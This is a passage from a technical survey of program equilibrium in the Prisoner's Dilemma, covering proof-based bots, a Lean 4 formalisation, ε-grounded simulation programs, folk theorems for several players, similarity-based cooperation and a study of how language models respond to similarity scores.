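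The tenth adds a third action to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "encroachment", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The task is to write a program that aims first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroaches only if it can get neither.

The correction to Example 5.3(a) settles the outcome of DupocBot against DIMCID. For large k, DIMCID always defects, so DupocBot finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates. DupocBot therefore also defects, and both programs get a payoff of 1.

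### Swapping cooperation and defection

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. The programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they take opposite actions, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would be the one to defect. But exchanging C and D in the programs does not exchange them in the proof system. If the system treats the two symbols differently, a statement about cooperation could have a slightly longer proof than the matching one about defection, and k could fall between the two lengths.

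Critch and colleagues left the proof system unspecified. Duclaux and colleagues, in their preprint of November 2026, choose one that treats the two actions alike. Their system S consists of Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, c and d, for cooperation and defection, and the axiom

(c = 0 and d = 1) or (c = 1 and d = 0).

The axiom states that the two symbols stand for 0 and 1 but leaves open which is which. S also includes the same axiom with c and d exchanged. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

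Exchanging c and d throughout any proof in S gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with the same number of symbols. The steps of logic remain valid because they do not depend on which of the two symbols occurs. The axioms of arithmetic contain neither symbol, and the exchanged version of the extra axiom is also an axiom. A statement therefore has a proof of at most k symbols if and only if the exchanged statement does.

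To apply this to programs, Duclaux and colleagues have S refer to each program by an expression that contains c and d, so that exchanging c and d turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's and vice versa. If S referred to each program by a fixed code number, the exchange would leave the number unchanged, and the statement would still be about the same program.

In their match, DupocBot(k) searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot", and CupodBot(k) searches for a proof of "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is the same statement after the exchange. So either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, contrary to what each had proved about the other. Both searches therefore fail, so DupocBot defects by default and gets 5, and CupodBot cooperates by default and gets 0. Both statements are true, but neither has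 a proof of at most k symbols.

This result holds for every k, whereas the results that use Löb's theorem hold only for large k. It confirms the conjecture for S but leaves the conjecture open for systems without this symmetry.

The table gives the payoffs for large k. The first number in each pair is the payoff of the player who submitted the program on the left.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC |
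|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |
| CupodBot | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | undecided |
| CIMCIC | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | undecided | 3, 3 |
| DIMCID | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

### Checking the results by machine

Mistakes are easy to make in such arguments, as the answer to Example 5.3(a) shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore formalised their results in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program, the kernel, checks every step. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code.

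It does not matter who or what wrote a proof if the kernel accepts it. But the kernel does not check whether a definition expresses the intended concept, so a sceptical reader must still examine the ten definitions on which all the results rest, and trust the existing library of mathematical logic on which they build. The formalisation proves what the programs do without running them, because their searches are finite but far too long to carry out.

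About 96,000 of the lines prove a single fact, that S can check its own proofs with moderate effort. Critch and colleagues had assumed that the effort is proportional to the length n of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16 in n. This is enough for the bounded theorem, which needs to check only proofs that are very short compared with k, but it suggests that a "large enough" k could be very large. Even if we ignore all constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ does not fall below k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². The true threshold may be much lower, because this is only an upper bound on the effort.

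Duclaux and colleagues believe theirs is the first such formalisation for programs with limited proof searches. An earlier Lean library by A. M. Berns covers the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues, which search for proofs without a limit. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, mentions a Lean 4 formalisation of proof-based games with software that writes the cooperation proofs automatically. This may be the same project.

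### Proving that a search will fail

Duclaux and colleagues determine the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs they study. The other nine all depend on whether one program can prove that another's search will fail.

Their main example is CupodTrollBot(k), which searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's program is CupodBot(k), defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Against DupocBot(k), no such proof exists, because the statement is false and S is sound, so CupodTrollBot cooperates at every k. We do not know what DupocBot does.

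DupocBot needs a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails. It isn't enough that S can prove DupocBot and CupodBot are different programs, because if S contained a contradiction, it could also prove they are the same. DupocBot's proof must therefore show that no proof of up to about k symbols leads to a contradiction. A similar problem arises for PrudentBot, which has no length limits and uses the stronger system PA+1 to solve it. For any particular k, S itself can rule out a short contradiction, if necessary by checking every text of up to k symbols, but DupocBot's proof must also fit within k symbols.

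Such a proof cannot always fit within k symbols. A counterexample is a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If it found a proof, it would cooperate, and the proven statement would be false. The search therefore fails, and the program defects. If S could always prove within k symbols that a failed search fails and what the program then does, S would have a proof of at most k symbols that this program defects. The search would have found that proof, which is a contradiction.

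This argument does not settle the match with CupodTrollBot, where the failed search concerns a simpler statement. Duclaux and colleagues relate the outcome of that match to a question about consistency. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. If DupocBot found its proof, then S could prove Con(n) for an n slightly below k, using only slightly more than k symbols. Friedman and Pudlák showed that S needs at least nᵋ symbols to prove Con(n), for some ε above zero. As far as Duclaux and colleagues know, it is an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

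If the proof fits within DupocBot's limit, DupocBot cooperates and both players get 3. If it does not, DupocBot defects and gets 5, while CupodTrollBot gets 0. The player who submitted DupocBot does better if the search fails. The outcome is uncertain because both programs have the same limit. If DupocBot's limit were sufficiently larger than CupodTrollBot's, DupocBot would find the proof and cooperate.

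The outcome of CupodBot against CIMCIC depends on which program finds a proof. If CIMCIC finds a proof of its conditional, both cooperate. If it does not, but CupodBot finds a proof that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Duclaux and colleagues ran experiments on which programs survive and how much information they need about one another. They assume that no proof that a search failed fits within the limit, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption.

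The same question arises for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues construct a version that cooperates if it finds one proof that the opponent cooperates with it and another that the opponent defects against DefectBot, each within k symbols. Critch and colleagues had asked whether such a program exists. DupocBot and this PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot because their proof searches fail, so PrudentBot must prove that such a search fails before it can cooperate with DupocBot or with its own copy. It cooperates with both if that proof fits within the limit; otherwise it defects against both, and each player gets 1. A much larger limit for the second search might replace PA+1, but Duclaux and colleagues use the same limit for both searches.

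## Cooperation by simulation, with two players and with more

A program that relies on proofs can cooperate only with opponents it can analyse. If the opponent is a large neural network, Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything about its output. Running the opponent is still easy, though. The simplest program of this kind runs the opponent's program X and copies the result:

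    RUN X with this program as its opponent;
    DO whatever X did.

In the AXRP interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld notes that this program would work if the players submitted one after the other. If Column knows that Row has submitted it, Column gets 3 with a program that cooperates and only 1 with a program that defects. But the players submit at the same time, and if both choose this program, each run waits for the result of the next, so neither program ever halts.

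### A small chance of cooperating without looking

Oesterheld's solution, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates outright with a small probability ε:

    WITH PROBABILITY ε: cooperate;
    OTHERWISE: run X with ε-grounded FairBot as its opponent, and do whatever X did.

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Row's program cooperates immediately with probability 0.05. Otherwise it simulates Column's program, which also cooperates immediately with probability 0.05, and so on. The probability that this chain reaches at least n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. At ε = 0.05, only about one chain in 170 reaches a hundred simulations.

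The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent. The program that simulated it copies that action, as does each earlier program in the chain. Two ε-grounded FairBots therefore always cooperate, however long the chain is.

To find the mean number of nested simulations, we add up the probabilities of reaching the first, the second, the third, and so on:

(1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + (1 − ε)³ + … = (1 − ε)/ε.

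This is 19 at ε = 0.05. Each player's program runs its own chain, so the match takes 38 simulations on average.

Filan finds this wasteful, since the programs simulate each other many times to reach a result that was certain from the start. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a good compiler could remove most of the work. If it detected the pattern, it could draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result directly. For two ε-grounded FairBots it would not need the length, because the chain ends in cooperation and every step copies it.

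### How small ε must be

If ε is too large, a player can exploit the unconditional cooperation. Suppose Row has submitted ε-grounded FairBot, and Column is considering a program that cooperates with it with probability q. Row's program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it copies a simulated run of Column's program, which cooperates with probability q. Row's overall probability of cooperating is therefore

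p = ε + (1 − ε)q.

The simulated run and Column's real run use different random numbers, so the two players' actions are independent. Column's expected payoff is

3qp + 5(1 − q)p + 1(1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 + 4p − q − qp.

(The remaining outcome, in which Column cooperates and Row defects, gives Column 0.) If we substitute for p, this becomes

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q².

At q = 1 the expression equals 3, the payoff of mutual cooperation. Because the q² term is negative, the curve bends downwards, so q = 1 is Column's best choice exactly when the slope there is not negative. That slope is (3 − 5ε) − 2(1 − ε) = 1 − 3ε, so full cooperation is a best response if and only if ε is at most 1/3.

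Checking only the program that always defects gives too high a limit on ε. That program gets 1 + 4ε, which is no more than 3 as long as ε is at most 1/2. But at ε = 0.4, where constant defection yields 2.6, a program that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02. If Column defects only occasionally, it gains 2 each time, because Row is nearly always cooperating. This makes Row's program defect occasionally too, and Column loses 3 each time it does, but that happens only 1 − ε times as often. Column therefore benefits from occasional defection if 2 exceeds 3(1 − ε), which again gives a limit of 1/3.

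*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives a limit of 2/3 on ε and credits it to Oesterheld's original paper. The limit differs because the note uses T = 4 instead of 5, so defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the opponent does. The q² term then vanishes and Column's payoff is 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q, so here it is enough to check the constant defector. The two players may also use different values of ε. One value, but not both, may be zero, which turns that player's program into the naive copier.

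If the temptation payoff T is larger, there may be no suitable ε. When T is 10, an occasional defection gains 7 and loses at most 3, so two ε-grounded FairBots are never in equilibrium. Two CliqueBots are still in equilibrium, because each is certain to defect against any other text.

### The cost of not looking

Unlike FairBot, ε-grounded FairBot is exploitable. It cooperates with probability ε against a program that always defects, so its average payoff is 1 − ε, slightly less than the minimax value of 1. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the simulations.

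| ε | Mean number of nested simulations between two copies | Payoff of a constant defector | Payoff of ε-grounded FairBot against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

Like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, when it could have got 5 by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan that this is not obviously a mistake, because a CooperateBot may be part of a larger plan. Suppose Column tosses a coin to choose between CooperateBot and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. If Row defects against both, Row gets 5 from CooperateBot and 1 from the other program, or 3 on average. If Row cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against the other program, Row gets 3 and 5, or 4 on average. Column can protect the second program in the same way by adding a third that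 tests how Row treats the second, and so on.

Filan objects that in real tournaments some people write bad programs, and a good entry should take advantage of them. Oesterheld accepts that a tournament entry should mostly try to exploit such programs, and that it could check for opponents that never read the other player's code, but he regards this check as a trick. Row really wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if Row defected, and it is hard to say what that means for a program that in fact cooperates.

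### Tit for tat in a single round

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous action. Oesterheld observes that ε-grounded FairBot works in much the same way. Its unconditional cooperation corresponds to the first round, and each simulation supplies the opponent's action in "the last round".

He generalises this to other two-player games with ε-grounded πBot, where π is a strategy for the repeated game. π must consist of an opening action and a response to each of the opponent's possible actions in the previous round. With probability ε, the program plays the opening action. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and plays π's response to the resulting action. The program is ε-grounded FairBot when π is tit for tat.

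The corresponding repeated game ends after each round with probability ε, and the programs' real actions are those of its final round. The programs' expected payoffs equal the expected totals in the repeated game multiplied by ε. For example, a player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, of which there are (1 − ε)/ε on average. Multiplying the total by ε gives 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is what a constant defector gets against ε-grounded FairBot. Oesterheld proves in general that the programs inherit such properties from the repeated-game strategies, including how far an opponent can exploit them.

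The limit on ε also carries over. A player who defects once against tit for tat, then cooperates again, gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, if there is one. Deterring this requires 2 ≤ 3(1 − ε), so ε must be at most 1/3. A harsher strategy, grim trigger, defects forever after a single defection and sustains cooperation for any ε up to 1/2. But ε-grounded πBot cannot implement grim trigger, which depends on the whole history, because the program can use only the opponent's latest action.

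### Do the different kinds of program cooperate with one another?

Researchers designed FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and ε-grounded FairBot to cooperate despite differences in how programs are written. Two players who share that aim might still choose different designs. Oesterheld shows that all four cooperate with one another, given one small change to PrudentBot, though he ignores limits on proof length for simplicity. CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

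CIMCIC's match with ε-grounded FairBot is the simplest to analyse. CIMCIC looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the opponent does too. This implication follows from the opponent's code, since ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies CIMCIC. CIMCIC therefore finds the proof and cooperates, and ε-grounded FairBot cooperates whichever branch it takes.

FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot only if it finds an unconditional proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates. If such a proof exists, FairBot cooperates, and so ε-grounded FairBot does too. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, as it does for two FairBots, and both programs cooperate.

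PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. ε-grounded FairBot does so only with probability 1 − ε, so the original PrudentBot would defect against it. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the proof exists and both programs cooperate. If θ is higher, PrudentBot defects and gets 1 + 4ε with the running payoffs, while ε-grounded FairBot gets 1 − ε. For the programs to cooperate, their designers therefore need some shared idea of how much unconditional cooperation is acceptable.

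The proofs are about a program that tosses coins, but Peano Arithmetic has no axioms about chance. Oesterheld therefore treats the program as deterministic, with a random string of bits as an additional input. With ε = 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright if the first three bits are zeros. A proof then needs to consider only two cases, depending on whether the string begins with three zeros.

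In each of these pairings, if ε is small enough, a player who switches to another program cannot get more than the payoff from mutual cooperation. Any two of the four programs therefore form an equilibrium.

### Why two opponents are harder than one

The obvious extension to three players is for each program to simulate both opponents unless the ε-branch applies. Each program then starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average. At ε = 0.05 this is 1.9, and each simulation starts another 1.9 on average, so the mean number of simulations is about 613 at the tenth level and keeps growing at deeper levels.

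Nor is this merely slow. Let h be the probability that such a program halts. It halts if it takes the ε-branch, or if both of the programs it runs halt, so

h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

The equation has two solutions, 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2, the smaller solution is the probability that the program halts. At ε = 0.05, that probability is only 1/19. Their argument covers any program of this kind that starts more than one simulation on average.

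In some games with more than two players, each program needs to simulate only one opponent. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including herself, and each defector keeps 2 for herself. Each program can simulate one randomly chosen opponent and copy its action. A defection then spreads from program to program, and for ε up to 1/3 the original defector loses more from this than it gains by defecting. It does not matter who defected first, because a defection hurts all the other players equally.

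It does matter in their main example. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to every player, or defect, which gives 8 to the defector alone. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 between players 2 and 3 in either direction. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 defects, player 2 gains 5. Player 3 can respond by defecting, which reduces player 2's payoff by 3, and player 1 can transfer another 3 from player 2 to player 3. Both punishments are needed to outweigh the gain.

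If player 1's program simulates only one opponent and that opponent defects, it cannot determine whether the opponent deviated first or was punishing someone else. When player 2 deviates, player 3's program also defects. If player 1's program simulates player 3, it then punishes player 3 by giving 3 to player 2, the original deviator. Cooper and colleagues show that no choice of simulation probabilities avoids this problem. To deter player 2, player 1's probability of simulating player 2 would have to exceed its probability of simulating player 3 by at least two thirds. To deter player 3, the opposite would have to hold.

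### A common depth from shared randomness

The simulations multiply because each program decides separately whether to stop. Cooper and colleagues instead let all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and stop at the first number below ε. The sequence is an input to the program, so a program that runs another can choose which part of the sequence to pass on. Their program is called the correlated ε-grounded πBot, and it works as follows:

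1. Count the numbers that come before the first one below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is zero, take the strategy's opening action.
3. Otherwise, run all the players' programs, including this one, on shortened versions of the sequence, with the first 1, 2, … up to T numbers removed.
4. Treat the results as the history of T rounds of a repeated game, and take the action that the strategy π prescribes after that history.

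For example, let ε be 0.05 and let the sequence begin 0.62, 0.31, 0.87, 0.02. The first number below ε is the fourth, so T is 3. The table shows what the program passes to its simulations.

| Sequence passed on | T in the simulation | Simulated round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, … | 0 | 1 |
| 0.87, 0.02, … | 1 | 2 |
| 0.31, 0.87, 0.02, … | 2 | 3 |

The real programs then act in round 4. The simulated programs in round 3 simulate rounds 1 and 2, those in round 2 simulate round 1, and those in round 1 stop immediately. Every simulation has a smaller T than the program that started it, so they all end. Nothing in a simulated program's input reveals that it is being simulated, because a random sequence with its first few numbers removed is still a random sequence.

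The number of simulations still grows exponentially with T. With three players and T = 3, each program starts 63 simulations, counting those inside other simulations. Most are duplicates, since there are only three programs and three simulated rounds, so a program that stores its results needs only nine runs. At T = 19, the mean for ε = 0.05, storage reduces the number from about 270 billion to 57. Cooper and colleagues prove that without storage the expected running time is infinite for small ε, even though the programs always halt.

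The programs can now respond to a full history, so they can use grim trigger or identify who defected first. If all players but one submit this program, everyone's expected payoff is exactly ε times their expected total payoff from the corresponding strategies in a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε. Cooper and colleagues use this equality to derive a folk theorem for programs from the one for repeated games. For any payoffs that are feasible with correlation and give every player more than the minimax value, there is an ε small enough that these programs reach them in equilibrium.

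Tennenholtz's theorem covers only independent randomisation, but the new one also allows the programs to correlate their choices. In fight-or-relinquish, for instance, they can use the first number in the shared sequence to decide who relinquishes, so each player's expected payoff is 5. However, the new theorem omits payoffs that give a player exactly their minimax value, such as (13/3, 1) in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

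### What the players must share

The programs also have private random numbers, but under the agreement they may use them only to punish. If a simulated program reads its private numbers, the simulation returns a special symbol instead of an action, and the other programs can treat the symbol as a deviation. Without this rule, a player could randomise privately, and the draw in the simulation would give no information about the draw in the real game. Filan remarked that the rule seems hard to coordinate on, since players may feel entitled to their own random numbers. Oesterheld conceded that one might allow harmless uses. For example, a player would not want to choose a password with numbers that everyone can read.

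The players can create the sequence much as Kalai and colleagues' devices create a shared lottery. Each player writes a random string of bits into its program, and the programs combine the strings into a seed from which they all generate the same numbers. But Cooper and colleagues note that a seed of finite length can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is a largest possible T. A program that knew it had reached that T would know that it was not in a simulation, and could safely defect. The researchers hope that with long seeds this would be too hard to work out.

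The players also have to agree to use the sequence in the same way. If they choose different values of ε, the programs still halt, because the count for the smallest ε falls with every level of simulation, but their play no longer exactly matches a repeated game. If they use different public sequences, they are no better off than players who share no random numbers. The original ε-grounded FairBot requires none of this coordination.

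DiGiovanni and Clifton's ε-grounded FairSIRBot also uses shared random numbers to stop its simulations together. It can read the probabilities in its opponents' mixed strategies, so one simulated round is enough to detect a deviation. Cooper and colleagues' programs get only one action from each run, so they need the longer history.

### When each program has its own random numbers

Cooper and colleagues also study the same program without a shared sequence. Each program uses a private sequence and passes parts of it to its simulations. The simulations still halt, and within each program's simulations all the players respond to one another as in a repeated game. But each program simulates a different game. One program may find that player 1 defected and everyone joined in the punishment, while another finds that everybody cooperated. In the real game, the first program is then the only one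 to punish player 1.

This does no harm in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, which Cooper and colleagues call additively separable payoffs. Expected payoffs in these games depend only on the frequency of each action, so it makes no difference whether the punishers act at the same time. The programs can reach all payoffs that are feasible without correlation and give every player more than the minimax value.

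The game with transfers is of this kind. Let players 2 and 3 defect if anyone has defected, and let player 1 take 3 from whoever defected first. If player 2 defects with probability q, the gain is 5q. Each of the other two programs detects the defection with probability at least q(1 − ε), and each punishment costs player 2 3. The net gain is therefore at most

5q − 6q(1 − ε),

which is negative if ε is below 1/6. At ε = 0.05 player 2 loses at least 0.7q.

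Even with two players, the longer history is an advantage over the original ε-grounded πBot. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 can keep 3 or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to 6, and player 2 then returns either 4 or 2. An agreement might require player 2 to return each amount about half the time. Player 1's program cannot distinguish this from always returning 2 if it sees only one simulated action. With a longer history, the players can agree that player 2 will alternate between the two amounts over the simulated rounds, and player 1's program can detect any departure.

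### Payoffs that simulation cannot reach

Separate random numbers are a serious obstacle when a punishment works only if several players carry it out together. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14, and those who do not defect get nothing. If all three defect, the third pirate gets nothing. A pirate can also hire a lawyer. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does. A single lawyer has no effect on a defector and costs the client one piece if nobody defects.

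Two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by both hiring lawyers, so a payoff of 10 each is individually rational. Tennenholtz's program sustains this outcome, as do the simulating programs if they share randomness. If their random numbers are separate, pirate 1 can profitably deviate with a program that finds the first number below ε and checks the next one, defecting if that number is less than ¾ and cooperating otherwise. The simulations remove numbers only from the front of the sequence, so the number checked is the same in all of them. In each opponent's simulations, pirate 1 therefore defects in every round with probability ¾ and cooperates in every round with probability ¼, in which case the opponent detects nothing.

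The other two programs use different sequences, so both detect the defection with probability only ¾ × ¾ = 9/16. If each then hires a lawyer, everyone gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, or 13 on average. Pirate 1's expected payoff is

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75,

which is more than 10. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets 14 three times in four and expects at least 10.5.

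In some games, player 1 can do better by simulating player 2 more than once. In another game, player 1 can keep 3 or send it to player 2, where it again becomes 6, but player 2 now either returns 4 or keeps everything. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2 once and sends the money if the simulated player 2 returns 4. If player 2 returns 4 with probability x, its expected payoff is x(2x + 6(1 − x)) = 6x − 4x². This is highest at x = ¾, where player 2 gets 2.25 instead of the 2 it would get by always returning 4. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return 4, player 2's expected payoff is 6x² − 4x³. This is highest at x = 1, so player 2 does best by always returning 4.

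Player 2's program in this equilibrium always returns 4 without running any simulations, so player 1's program can simulate it any number of times. If each program sampled the other repeatedly, the simulations would again multiply.

Cooper and colleagues therefore ask what any program based on simulation could achieve without shared randomness. They call a program simulationist if it uses its opponents' code only by running it. When it runs an opponent, it may supply only the submitted programs or other simulationist programs as input. Without this restriction, a program could run its opponent against a CliqueBot-like program to learn about the opponent's text indirectly. They also exclude programs that punish a deviation by running forever.

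For each random sequence, such a program has a depth, which is the largest number of simulations nested within one another. A player can write a program that deviates only when its depth is at least some number t. An opponent can detect this only by simulating the program at depth t or more, which requires the opponent's own depth to be at least t + 1, so some player's program always simulates too deeply for the others to check.

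In the pirates' game this rules out full cooperation. Choose the largest t such that pirate 1's program has depth t or more with probability at least ¾, and let pirate 1 defect at those depths. As before, only lawyers can deter this. Let d be the probability that pirate 1 defects and s the probability that pirate 2 detects it, and suppose that pirate 3 always does. Pirate 1 gains 4 after an undetected defection and loses 1 whenever both lawyers appear, so deterrence requires

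4d(1 − s) ≤ s.

Since d is at least ¾, s must be too, so pirate 2's program must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least ¾. But pirate 2 could then defect at those depths, and by the same argument pirate 1's program would have to reach depth t + 2 with probability at least ¾. This contradicts the choice of t as the largest such number.

Comparing texts avoids this difficulty because every program reads the same text and finds the same mismatch, even if the deviator would have defected only rarely. Programs that run one another without shared randomness do face it, so they can reach only some of the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues leave open which payoffs these are, even for two players. Oesterheld told Filan that he expects proof-based programs with shared randomness to reach the full set, probably by combining proofs with ε-grounding, but nobody had published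 a proof of this.

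## Programs that know only part of the opponent's code

Nearly all the programs described so far read their opponent's entire text. In practice, companies rarely publish their software in full, and an AI system may have too many parameters for another system to read. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues asked what players can achieve if each program receives a single number measuring how different the two programs are.

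### Cooperation below a threshold

The simplest program of this kind has a threshold θ. It cooperates if the number it receives is at most θ, and otherwise defects. If the players submit thresholds θ₁ and θ₂, player i's program receives

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Zᵢ,

where Zᵢ is random noise, drawn separately for each player. Oesterheld and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = G, T = G + 1, P = 1 and S = 0, so defecting always gains a player 1 and costs the other player G.

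Suppose G is 3 and the noise is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the number consists only of noise and never exceeds 1, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. Now let Row lower the threshold to 1 − x, where x is at most one half. The programs now differ by x. Column's program cooperates if x + Z is at most 1, which has probability 1 − x. Row's program cooperates if x + Z is at most 1 − x, which has probability 1 − 2x. Row therefore expects

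3(1 − x) + 1 × 2x = 3 − x,

which is less than before. Row's program defects twice as often as Column's, but each defection by Column costs Row three times as much as Row gains from one of its own. If Row lowers the threshold further, its program always defects and Column's cooperates even less. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because Row's program still always cooperates while Column's sometimes defects. Two thresholds of 1 are therefore in equilibrium.

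For uniform noise between 0 and any ε, and G of at least 2, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium either both thresholds are zero or less and both programs always defect, or the thresholds are equal and lie between 0 and ε. The amount of noise does not matter, because the players can scale their thresholds to match, but the shape of its distribution does. If G is 2 and the noise is normally distributed, the common threshold can be no higher than the mean, so each program cooperates at most half the time.

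Whether full cooperation is an equilibrium also depends on the payoffs. In the running example, where T is 5, defecting against a cooperator gains 2 instead of 1, and full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium under uniform noise. If both thresholds are 1 and Row lowers its own by x, Row expects 3 + x − 2x², which is 3.125 at x = ¼, compared with 3 from full cooperation. Equal thresholds of up to 2/3 are still equilibria, and at 2/3 each player expects about 2.56. CliqueBot achieves full cooperation with these payoffs because any change to the text makes it defect for certain, whereas a small change of threshold makes the opponent only slightly more likely to defect.

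The players must also be able to trust the number. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who try to forge a difference of zero. Suppose G is 3, both thresholds are 1, and each player's forgery succeeds with probability f. A player who switches to constant defection then expects a payoff of 3f + 1, so cooperation is stable only if f is at most 2/3.

### What the measure of difference determines

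Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem for two players: every individually rational outcome that is feasible without correlation is an equilibrium outcome under some measure of difference between the programs. The measure is 0 if both players submit their agreed programs and 1 if either submits anything else. Each agreed program plays its part in the target outcome if the measured difference is at most one half, and otherwise punishes the opponent. This is Tennenholtz's construction, except that the measure compares the programs, rather than the programs comparing each other.

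One bit of information is therefore enough, but someone has to choose the measure to suit the agreement. Suppose G is 2 and the agreement requires Row always to cooperate and Column to cooperate two-thirds of the time. Under the measure in the proof, the two players' programs then count as identical even though they differ, and two copies of Row's program count as different.

More natural measures rule out such lopsided agreements in some games. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the measure treats the players alike, that a program appears at least as close to its own copy as to any other program, and that a player can choose any action while appearing as different as possible from the opponent. They also assume a symmetric game in which each player's payoff is the sum of a contribution from each player's action. They prove that an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other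 equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Roughly, this is because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

Tennenholtz's theorem, by contrast, allows a whole region of equilibrium payoffs, so the players still have to bargain over which one to choose. The uniqueness result does not cover the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. Its payoffs are not sums of this kind, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but 1 against a defector.

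### Learning to use the number

In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn such equilibria. They used a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each action is a mathematical function. One function represents full cooperation, another represents full defection, and the payoffs depend on how close the players' functions are to these two. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks took turns learning, each improving its payoff against the other's current version.

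Networks that started from random settings failed to cooperate. In all 26 runs, at least one player ended with a payoff below −5, and the average was −5.26. Cooperating with similar opponents raises a network's payoff only if its opponent does the same, so neither network could gain by starting first.

The researchers then repeated the experiment, but first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Of the 28 runs, 26 ended in partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparatory training but soon became less cooperative when they trained against each other.

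These experiments assumed a trustworthy measure of difference. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, examined where such a measure might come from and how language models respond to it. They gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar each was to its opponent in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six models always defected at 0, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent and never at 100.

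Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. A high score may therefore produce cooperation even when it gives no evidence of how the opponent will act.

The language models also faced a different decision from the players in the 2023 game, because they chose an action after seeing the score. Many reasoned that a similar opponent would make the same choice. This argument fails under causal decision theory, because one player's choice does not cause the other's. Players who submit programs do not need it, since changing a program changes the number the opponent's program receives.

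### A belief about the opponent's program

Partial visibility can also mean a chance of being detected. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) models players who think that others may notice a change of strategy and respond to it, and *Translucent Players* (2016) gives an example in which the other player notices with a fixed probability. In the running example, suppose Row expects mutual cooperation but thinks that Column would detect a switch to defection with probability q and then defect too. Row's expected payoff from switching is q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q, so Row will cooperate if q is at least one half.

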